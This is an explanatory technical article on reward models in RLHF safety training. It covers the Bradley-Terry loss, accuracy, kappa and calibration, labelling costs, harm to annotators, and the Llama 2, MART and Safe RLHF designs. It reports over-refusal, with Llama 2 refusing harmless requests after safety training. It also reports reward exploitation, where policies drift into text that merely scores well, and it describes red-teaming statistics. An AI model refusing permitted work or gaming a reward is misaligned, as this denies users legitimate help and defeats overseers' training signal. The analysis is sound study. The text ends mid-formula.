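# Reward models as stand-ins for human preference in safety training, and how closely they agree with human annotators

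## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and how agreement with people is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, an estimate of how good people would find the answer or, in safety training, how safe they would find it. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fit reward models to choices that paid annotators make between pairs of answers, then use the scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, to distinguish it from the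 reward model.

In the third step, the score replaces a human reader, and researchers disagree about how well it does so. Some find the scores accurate enough to replace annotators in training. Others argue that the scores fail once a policy trains against them, that one number cannot represent people who disagree, or that written rules are a better standard than annotators' preferences. Part of the dispute arises because agreement can be measured in several ways, and a reward model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

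### From predicting words to scoring answers

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers. In an early and much-copied example, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a language model. At each turn, the worker chose between two answers. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful answer, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The team dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight.

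A reward model is built from an ordinary language model, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at each one. A final layer, the language-modelling head, turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how developers replace that head with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a single number. The network could produce such a number at every token, but the standard recipe set out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) keeps only the one at the last token, where the network has processed the whole answer. Reward models built this way range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

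### The Bradley-Terry formula

Annotators supply choices and the network supplies numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

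The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a single score means nothing on its own. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

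loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

| Score gap | Predicted share preferring the higher-scored answer | Loss if the annotator chose the higher-scored answer | Loss if the annotator chose the lower-scored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Confident mistakes dominate the reward model's updates. When the model scores two responses 2 points apart, the loss is 0.13 if it ranks them as the annotator did and 2.13 if it ranks them the wrong way round. The wrong ranking also produces a push on the gap about seven times as strong (0.88 against 0.12, from the derivative of the loss).

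Suppose annotators disagree, and 73 out of 100 prefer A to B. The total loss over those 100 comparisons is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by almost exactly 1, because the formula then predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. In the ideal case, then, the size of the gap indicates what share of people would prefer the higher-scored answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several assumptions behind that ideal: the model has no outcome for "equally good", it compresses every quality of an answer into one number, and it takes preferences to be transitive. The model also requires the gaps between scores to add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2, so the model predicts that 88% of people will prefer A to C, even if a direct comparison gives a different result. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert,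 Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace deeper premises back through economics and control theory, including the premises that any preference can be measured as a quantity and that a higher measured reward means better behaviour. They point out that control engineers could rely on a fixed reward function, whereas people's preferences drift over time.

Developers have addressed some of these weaknesses, though the unmodified formula is still the default. Many score safety and helpfulness separately. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores. The margin was larger when annotators felt more strongly, so a clear preference required a wider gap for the loss to be small.

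### Three uses of the score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, over many thousands of prompts. Left alone, this can pull the policy into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

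total reward = score − λ × drift

The drift term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under the starting model. If an answer has become 20 times as probable, it contributes log 20, or about 3. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set λ to 0.05 for their training runs in *RewardBench 2*. At that value, the penalty for this answer is 0.15 of a score point.

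λ sets how strongly the penalty restrains the policy, and it is typically small. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001 and saw drift stay mostly below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Lambert derives the exact policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. This policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 when λ is 1, and by e^20, or close to 500 million, when λ is 0.05. Real runs stop well short of that, but the arithmetic shows how a scoring error that would look minor on a single pair can have a large effect in training.

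Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The effective drift is roughly the logarithm of N, by a formula that Bai and colleagues quote from earlier work. Best-of-16 therefore amounts to a drift of about 2.8, far less than a long reinforcement learning run can produce.

The third use, filtering, lies between these two. Developers generate a batch of answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert), keep those with the best scores and fine-tune the policy on them as if people had written them as examples. They can keep the best answer to each prompt, or the best answers overall. In a small example of Lambert's with five prompts and four answers each, the first rule takes one answer per prompt, while the second takes two answers to the third prompt and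 none to the fifth. The second rule compares scores across prompts, which the reward model was not trained to do. Every comparison in the training data is between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and a 0.7 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 0.7 on another. Calling an answer unsafe because its score falls below a fixed cut-off has the same problem.

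### Pairwise accuracy

The most common measure of agreement is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the annotator's preferred answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable share is usually below 100% because annotators disagree with each other. If a quarter of them prefer answer B to answer A, even a model that always predicts the majority's choice will be wrong about a quarter of the time on that pair.

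Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Bai and colleagues found that one of their reward models got 74% of comparisons right on answers from their earliest policy and 67% on answers from their later, better ones. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and a policy produces more of them as training proceeds. Accuracy also depends on the number of alternatives. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, also reports a stricter best-of-N accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the preferred answer outscores every alternative. If its errors were independent, a model that is right on 90% of single pairs would score the preferred answer above all three alternatives about 73% of the time. Malik and colleagues' benchmark uses this format, with one right answer among four for most of its questions. Guessing on those questions yields 25%, compared with 50% on pairs,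 so a score of 75% on one kind of test is not comparable to 75% on the other.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some errors do more damage than others. Reinforcement learning generally makes an answer more probable when its score exceeds the policy's current average. If the reward model wrongly ranks a bad answer above a mediocre one but scores both below that average, training makes both less probable and the mistake does little harm. A mistake about an answer that the policy almost never writes also has almost no effect. A high score for a bad answer that the policy writes often is the more worrying error, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish it from the others.

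### Kappa

Safety work often needs labels in place of comparisons: a rater reads one answer and marks it safe or unsafe. Raw agreement on such labels is misleading, because most answers are safe and two raters who pay no attention will still agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each flag 10% of answers. By chance they would both flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Out of 1,000 answers, each rater flags 100, and 91% agreement means that 55 of those are the same answers. At least one rater flags 145 answers, and both flag only 38% of those.

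For comparisons, chance agreement is 50% if the order of the two answers is random, so a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to 75% raw agreement. This means that 91% agreement on safety labels and 75% agreement on pairs can represent the same improvement over guessing. Reporting the two percentages side by side will make the labels look far more reliable than they are.

Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most items, if one label is much more common than the other. Medical statisticians have studied this well-known weakness most. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a case in which two examiners gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Because 52 of the 53 shared ratings were "yes", kappa was only 0.18. When the analysts changed the shared ratings to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to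 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the effect becomes visible once one label covers more than about 60% of cases, and that an alternative statistic, AC1, is more stable. Unsafe answers are rare in ordinary traffic and common in sets of adversarial prompts, so a kappa from one setting is a poor guide to the other. Kappa is best read alongside the raw agreement and the share of answers that each rater flagged.

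### Calibration

Calibration is how accurately the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer the higher-scored one. If a calibrated reward model gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of being preferred, people prefer it in about 73% of such pairs. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the absolute difference between predicted and observed frequency across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each.

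A reward model can be accurate without being calibrated. Doubling every score leaves the rankings and therefore the accuracy unchanged, but a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer from 73% to 88%. In the experiments of *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), one variant of Bradley-Terry training gained some accuracy but tended to lose calibration. A model that gives every answer the same score predicts 50% for every pair, so it is perfectly calibrated when the pairs are in random order, but it can't identify the preferred answer.

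Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness-only reward models were very well calibrated, and that those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. They took this as a reason to trust the score in training, but only for answers like those in the training data, and they saw calibration worsen at high scores. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on the RewardBench 2 questions and found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest, though still imperfect, for the overall benchmark score. Among the individual categories, it was strongest for safety questions and questions that test whether an answer stays on topic. Because RewardBench 2 designates one answer as correct, they measured whether confidence tracks correctness. They did not measure whether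 a 73% prediction matches a 73-to-27 split among people, which would take many annotators per pair.

### Rank correlation between whole systems

Developers often care more about which of several trained models is best than about single answers. They can rank the models by average reward score, rank them again by human judgement, and compare the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation measures the match on a scale from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It can be high even when the rankings disagree about the best model. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the top two are swapped, the correlation is still 0.9, but a developer who relies on the reward score will release the model that people rank second. Statistics that weight positions differently can give very different results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares a ranking of reward models from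 its own test with the ranking of the policies trained on them. The match between these two rankings is 0.37 on Spearman's measure and 0.93 on NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the list.

That comparison ranks reward models, whereas the earlier example ranked policies. Much of the published evidence is of this kind, testing whether a reward model that does well on a benchmark also produces a better system. The result depends on how the reward model is used. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 (Pearson's, which uses the values and not just their order) between benchmark score and results in best-of-16 sampling. The link was weak with reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark trained about equally good policies, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy.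 Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each. They found rank correlations between accuracy and training outcomes below 0.4, and sometimes below zero, even with versions of accuracy adjusted for harmless errors. Their main experiments used another reward model in place of human judgments, so they test how well accuracy predicts training outcomes and are only indirect evidence of what people would think.

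### Pairs, labels and systems

A reward model can agree with human annotators on which of two responses is better, on absolute safety labels, or on how systems rank. These are separate kinds of agreement, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A comparison establishes only which of two answers is better, so accuracy on pairs does not show whether a reward model can label a single answer as harmful or acceptable. Both answers to a request for help with a robbery may be harmful, and a model that always scores the less harmful one higher has perfect pairwise accuracy even if no score separates harmful answers from acceptable ones. Whether such a score exists has to be tested directly. Bai and colleagues ran one such test on a public set of chatbot conversations with harmful replies marked, and the marked replies scored significantly lower. This is encouraging, but two groups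 can differ on average and still overlap too much for any cutoff to separate them well.

A reward model with low accuracy on pairs of responses can still rank two systems correctly, and one with high accuracy can rank them wrongly. If people prefer system X to system Y on 60% of prompts, a reward model that is right on only 65% of pairs, with random errors, will prefer X on 53% of them. Over 5,000 prompts, that is enough to put X first almost every time. But if people prefer X on 55% of prompts and Y writes longer answers, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs can prefer X on only 45% and put Y first, because its errors all favour longer answers. Random errors average out over many prompts but systematic errors do not, and pairwise accuracy does not distinguish between them.

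A version of this problem appeared in the Anthropic experiments. On the Bradley-Terry scale, one score point is worth about 174 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess, so the rise in reward during training predicts how much more often people should prefer the new policy to the old one. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training. The policy had improved a good deal, but the ratings did not match the reward model's predictions.

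## Why people cannot judge every output: the case for a trained substitute

Anthropic could ask crowdworkers to compare snapshots of its policy because there were only a few. A training run produces far more answers than that. Developers who defend reward models argue that people cannot judge all of these answers, so a substitute is necessary, and that a trained score is an acceptable one. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave the usual justification in *MART*, where they set out to automate safety testing at Meta. They used a reward model in place of exhaustive human feedback because such feedback is costly and hard to collect.

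A reward model is an acceptable substitute for human judges if its scores match their judgement well enough. It is necessary if there are too many outputs for people to judge with the time and money available, and developers have published enough figures to check this.

### The size of one training run

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the fuller public accounts of how chat models are trained, in this case Meta's. At each step of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote 512 answers for the reward models to score. A run took 200 to 400 steps, so it produced 102,400 to 204,800 answers. The average answer in Meta's comparison data was 234 tokens long, or perhaps 175 words, so a minute is a reasonable estimate of the time a person needs to read and judge one. At that pace, judging every answer in a single run would take about 1,700 to 3,400 hours.

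A step on the largest model took about 330 seconds, so the whole run would take 18 to 37 hours. Judging each batch in another 330 seconds would require about 93 people reading at once, day and night, and would double the length of the run. They could not read ahead, because each step changes the policy that writes the next batch of answers. If a labelling firm took a day to return each batch, the run would last 200 to 400 days.

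### What the labels cost

The wages for one run are a smaller obstacle than the delay. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the technical report on a family of open reward models, gives the cost of a comparison as $0.10 to $0.70 and the annotator's time as 10 seconds to 5 minutes. At those prices, having people judge every answer in a Llama 2 run would cost between $10,000 and $143,000.

Simple labels are cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 5,000 labels cost $416, about 8 cents each, at a pay rate of £9 an hour. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure of $1.30 to $1.55 per human example, against one or two cents for an AI-made one. The paper derives the human price, which covers a whole conversation, from what Anthropic spent on crowdworkers in 2022. Most of those conversations had one to four turns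 with a comparison at each, so a single comparison often cost much less.

Meta's annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons, 7 to 14 times the number of answers in one training run, and for each comparison they wrote a prompt and read two answers. For a single run, the reward models therefore took more human work than the judgement they replaced, so the claim that human judgement costs too much is weak. The claim is much stronger for a whole development programme, because the reward models are reused. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model, in several sizes, and also used the reward models to pick the best of many sampled answers and to choose among experimental variants before paying people to evaluate the major ones.

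### Why labels expire

Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches. Each new version of the chat model produced different answers from the last, and Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. They therefore considered it important to gather new comparisons using the newest version before each round of training.

Old preference labels can become less useful as the policy changes, even though they remain correct. Suppose an annotator preferred a polite refusal to a set of burglary instructions. Once the policy refuses every such request, the reward model has to tell a good refusal from a curt or preachy one, and the old comparison contains no information about that difference. This may be part of why Bai and colleagues' reward model did worse on answers from later policies. Old data can still be useful as a base,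 and Meta saw no harm from keeping public comparison sets in its training mix.

Developers still need human labelling after they train a reward model. People judge a sample of answers between rounds of training, and the reward model scores the rest during each round. If a developer stops collecting new comparisons, the reward model will become less accurate as the policy improves.

### Why safety labels cost more

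Annotators working on safety first have to write a prompt that is likely to draw an unsafe answer, and this gets harder as the model improves. Touvron and colleagues at Meta found that, over several rounds, successful attacks on their smallest chat model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per hour for each red-teamer (a person who tries to make a model misbehave). The average time needed to get one unsafe answer therefore rose from 33 minutes to more than two hours. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic paid some of its red-teamers $20 an hour. At that wage, the labour cost of one unsafe answer would rise from about $11 to $44. More than 350 people took part in Meta's red-teaming, and 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks in Anthropic's.

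Many of the resulting comparisons do not show the line between safe and unsafe answers. Only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, while 47% paired two safe answers and 35% paired two unsafe ones.

Some outputs take expertise to judge, which makes human review more expensive. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could judge the replies. A layperson may well rate a confident but useless recipe as more harmful than a terse and accurate one. Paying workers by the task also encouraged shortcuts. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, and about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

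Professionals cost far more than crowdworkers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), described an unemployed writer who followed an advertisement for copywriting work from $45 an hour. It led to Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers and says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. On the writer's first project, people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and grading criteria, and each task took several hours. The $45 is one advertised rate for a different job from comparing answers, but at that rate the 3,400 hours of reading in a long Llama 2 run would cost about $154,000. Chemists or security specialists presumably charge more.

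### Harm to the people who read harmful text

Safety annotation can also harm the people who do it. The best clinical evidence comes from a related job, content moderation for online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also separately studied 45 workers in the United States, comparing moderators with data labellers and support staff who did not expect to see graphic material. About 26% of the surveyed moderators scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. In clinical interviews, the American moderators had much more severe trauma symptoms than the comparison group, so ordinary labelling is probably not the main hazard. However, moderators see images and video as well as text, and the researchers attribute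 much of the risk to working conditions and coping styles as well as to exposure.

The psychological harm from moderating content may continue after moderators leave the job. Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet* describes a 2026 survey of 134 moderators from 12 African countries. More than half had moderate to severe distress, and former moderators were worse off than current ones. The article also mentions a *Time* investigation which found that OpenAI had paid outsourced workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to screen sexually violent material.

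Evidence on red-teaming itself is thinner and more mixed. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) had 20 South Korean graduates of regional universities spend 45 minutes drawing out a chatbot's prejudices about that group. Distress and negative mood each rose by about one standard deviation, a large effect, while individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The study had no control group, and it measured people just after the task, so it cannot show lasting damage. It also screened out applicants with certain trauma symptoms, who might have fared worse.

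Anthropic's workers, by contrast, mostly enjoyed the task and reported few negative emotions. They could choose topics within their own tolerance, and those who reviewed other people's attacks could preview a conversation and skip it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) argues that such results do not hold for everyone. Unlike moderators, who only look at harmful material, red-teamers have to play the person who wants it, and some have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, describes a marginalised job that often lacks employer support.

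A reward model can score a hundred thousand hostile exchanges without anyone having to read them, which strengthens the case for a substitute. People still have to read harmful answers to train the reward model, and again each time the labels become outdated.

### Labelling fewer answers

Developers could also reduce labeling costs by choosing more carefully which answers to label. If a reward model gives answer A a 95% chance of beating answer B, an annotator's judgment will usually add little information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, other things being equal, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that A wins. This value is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for the 95% pair, so labeling the even pair provides about five times as much information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026)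 treats this as a problem in experimental design and extends it to the choice of annotator, since some people judge more reliably than others.

In practice the gain has been hard to find. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested selective labelling on four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. At each step the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, a rule picked the pairs to label, and the policy trained on those pairs. One rule picked pairs at random, while the other chose the prompts where the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs whose answers differed most in implied reward. Both rules had the same labelling budget, and the prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions.

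The selective rule had no consistent advantage over random selection in how often the trained policy beat its starting point, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help in one case, training Gemma-2B for harmlessness. With random selection, some runs collapsed, and the model's accuracy on standard ability tests fell by about 10 or 12 points on average, depending on the judge, whereas it barely changed with selective labelling.

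This is good evidence against one recipe but weaker evidence against the idea behind it. AI judges supplied all the labels, so the result may not carry over to human annotators, whose labels are noisier in different ways. The 20-fold overhead would also matter less if a person spent a minute on each label. The rule's second stage favours lopsided pairs, whereas the simple theory favours close ones.

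*Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some support for being selective in another way, by checking comparisons before training on them. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding checked comparisons improved it steadily. Humans worked on only a couple of percent of the final pool. Oh and colleagues suspect that random selection did well in their tests because the current policy had just generated every answer. If they are right, a developer with a limited budget should put recent answers and careful checking ahead of sophisticated methods for choosing what to label.

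Developers would still need a substitute even if they cut human labels tenfold. If people judge only one answer in ten, the developer must either discard the other nine or have something else score them.

### Money, delay and consistency

Cheaper human labels would remove the cost obstacle. At the 8 cents paid for a hate-speech label, people could judge every answer in a Llama 2 run for $8,500 to $17,000, a small sum for a large developer.

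Delay is the strongest reason for a substitute. Even free labels would arrive too late for a training step that lasts five and a half minutes. The problem is worse when a person is waiting for the answer. In Anthropic's red-teaming, one version of the assistant wrote 16 answers at every turn, and the worker saw the two that the reward model rated least harmful. No human reader could have sorted 16 answers during a live conversation. An AI judge might be fast enough, but it would also be a substitute for the annotator.

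A reward model with fixed weights is also consistent, giving the same answer the same score every time. When Ganguli and colleagues had several people rate the success of the same 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale, agreement was only 0.32, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters. It rose to 0.55 at best, when the team reduced the scale to success or failure and left out the original attacker's own rating. If a different group of people scored each batch, part of any change in scores between steps would come from the change of raters.

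Random disagreement largely averages out, but a reward model repeats its mistake on every similar answer in the run, and the policy has 200 to 400 updates to learn from it.

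## How a safety score and a helpfulness score steer training

A reward model trained only on safety comparisons pushes a policy towards refusing every request, since that is the surest way to avoid harmful answers. One trained only on helpfulness comparisons pushes it towards answering everything. Several developers have therefore scored safety and helpfulness separately. Reinforcement learning optimizes a single reward, however, so they still have to decide how to combine the two scores. Their designs treat borderline requests very differently.

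### Why one score became two

Two answers that Meta published from its Llama 2 work show how safety and helpfulness scores can conflict. Meta's reward models score each quality from 0 to 1. An answer that explained step by step how organisers set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. In the other answer, the model refused to help someone sell customers cars that don't run, which scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

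A single reward model has to compromise between such judgements, and it can give two answers the same score even when every annotator has a clear preference. Suppose 100 annotators compare a detailed answer to a risky question with a refusal. Fifty judge helpfulness and all choose the detailed answer, while the other fifty judge safety and all choose the refusal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss over those 100 comparisons is lowest when both answers get the same score.

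Meta's team also suspected that a single reward model would have a harder task, because a good answer to an ordinary question may be a bad answer to a hostile one. The model would have to recognise hostile prompts as well as pick better answers. Their evidence was indirect. The safety reward model did best on safety comparisons, and the helpfulness reward model did best on helpfulness comparisons.

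*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, came closer to directly testing whether separate labels help. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The more helpful answer is complete and well organised, while the safer one refuses and mentions the legal risks. Annotators who must pick the better answer have to weigh safety against helpfulness, and they will weigh them differently. The team had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then had the same answers labelled with one overall preference and used those labels to train a policy conventionally. That policy became much more helpful, but it gained far less in harmlessness than the policy trained on separate labels. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other less often when they gave one overall preference. The two runs also used different training methods,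 and GPT-4 judged the outcomes, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the full method than for separate labelling alone.

### Llama 2: switching between two scores

Meta gave its annotators separate guidelines for safety and helpfulness. For safety, they chose the safer of two replies and recorded whether each one was safe. Meta excluded every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer replies anyway. So on whether people prefer safe replies to unsafe ones, the safety data reflects Meta's belief rather than the annotators' choices.

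Helpfulness data made up a tenth of the safety reward model's training data. This improved its accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe, presumably because such answers often differ only in quality. Both reward models started from versions of the chat model so that they would have roughly the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to invented facts because it could not identify them as false.

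The margin that Meta subtracted in the loss depended on whether annotators rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(gap − margin))]

The larger of the two settings the team tested used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If an annotator called one answer significantly better and the reward model scored it 3 points higher, the loss was 0.69, the same as for equal scores without a margin. At a gap of 5 points, the loss fell to 0.13. Accuracy rose by one or two percentage points on the clearest pairs, but the larger margins lowered it slightly on the closest ones.

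The margin also changes how to interpret the gap between two answers' scores. If 73% of people prefer one answer, the ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 1. With a margin of 3 on every comparison, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.5, which the Bradley-Terry formula would convert to a 97% preference. Meta's team saw the margin push scores towards the two ends of the scale and recommended more work on calibration, since reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

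The safety reward model was trained with an extra loss term that taught it to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, which comparisons alone cannot do. The term raised the share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5 from 73% to 90%.

During reinforcement learning, a simple rule chose which of the two scores to use:

reward = safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or the safety score was below 0.15

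reward = helpfulness score, in all other cases

The team then converted the chosen score from the 0-to-1 scale back to an unbounded one, standardised it, and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

On Meta's safety test set, 55% of unsafe answers scored below the safety model's 0.15 cut-off and were flagged (a recall of 0.55). Of all the flagged answers, 89% were unsafe (a precision of 0.89). Unsafe answers are rarer in ordinary traffic than in this test set, so safe answers would probably make up a larger share of those flagged there.

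A cut-off of 0.5 would have caught about 90 of the 100, but with more false alarms. Meta could use the lower cut-off because it was a backup. On prompts with a risk tag, the safety score applied whatever its value, so the 45 missed answers did damage only on untagged prompts, where the damage could be large. On those prompts, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 received a reward of 0.14, while one with a score of 0.16 received its full helpfulness score, which could be close to 1.

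Tagged prompts had the opposite weakness. Their reward didn't include helpfulness, so a curt refusal could score as high as a considerate, useful answer. Meta's experiments suggest that safety training made the model overcautious. The team trained six versions of the model, each on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose a great deal and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the model refused harmless requests more often. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

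In one of Meta's published examples, a user asks for jokes to use at a comedy roast. The model version trained on 10% of the safety data wrote some, and the reward models scored its answer 0.18 for safety and 0.66 for helpfulness. The version trained on all the safety data refused, and its answer scored 0.93 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness. Many people would think the refusal was the worse answer. An average helpfulness score that stays flat as safety data is added is therefore weak evidence that safety training did not make the model less helpful, particularly when the score comes from the developer's own reward model.

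### MART: two thresholds at once

Ge and colleagues reused Llama 2's two reward models but applied both scores to every answer instead of switching between them. The policy answers a batch of hostile prompts, then trains only on the answers whose safety score and helpfulness score each exceed a threshold. This is the filtering use of a reward model described earlier.

Three published examples show how this works.

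| Request | Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words that parents should avoid, in English and Spanish | A list of them | 0.02 | 0.61 | Rejected |
| A tweet claiming that a named person takes hard drugs, like everyone in San Francisco | A short refusal that calls the claim a harmful stereotype | 0.91 | 0.27 | Rejected |
| Questions to ask an accountant in order to skip taxes | A warning that this is illegal, then questions about legal ways to save | 0.91 | 0.85 | Kept |

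Under the Llama 2 rule, the short refusal and the tax answer would earn the same reward on a tagged prompt, because their safety scores are equal. Ge and colleagues' rule keeps only the tax answer. The list of swear words is a more doubtful case, because the parent gave a plausible reason for asking and a safety score of 0.02 puts the list at the bottom of the scale, where one would expect far more dangerous material.

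The team tried safety thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and helpfulness thresholds from 0 to 0.6. A safety threshold of 0.8 and a helpfulness threshold of 0.4 worked best, though results changed little across the range. Lower thresholds admitted more training examples, but of lower quality, and more data did not always produce a better policy.

High thresholds can leave too little to train on. In the first round few answers passed, so the team produced more by putting a safety instruction in front of each prompt. In the last round they sampled several answers to each prompt and, where more than one passed, picked among them at random. An answer with a safety score of 0.99 was therefore no more likely to be picked than one with 0.81, so training pushed the policy toward extreme scores less than reinforcement learning would have. A prompt for which no answer passes contributes no example of a good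 reply, and those are likely to be the prompts on which the policy most needs one.

Even though training required helpfulness, the reward model's helpfulness scores on the team's own test prompts were 3% to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first.

### Safe RLHF: a safety weight that moves

Fixed thresholds do not adjust to how safe the policy has become. Dai and colleagues wanted training to emphasize safety more when the policy was giving harmful answers and less when it was not.

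Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. The workers then ranked the answers to each prompt for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-harmful marks trained a "cost model", which gives more harmful answers higher numbers.

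For each pair of answers, the cost model's loss has three terms. With σ(z) standing for 1 / (1 + e^−z), the function in the Bradley-Terry formula, it is

loss = −log σ(cost of more harmful answer − cost of less harmful answer) − log σ(s₁ × cost₁) − log σ(s₂ × cost₂)

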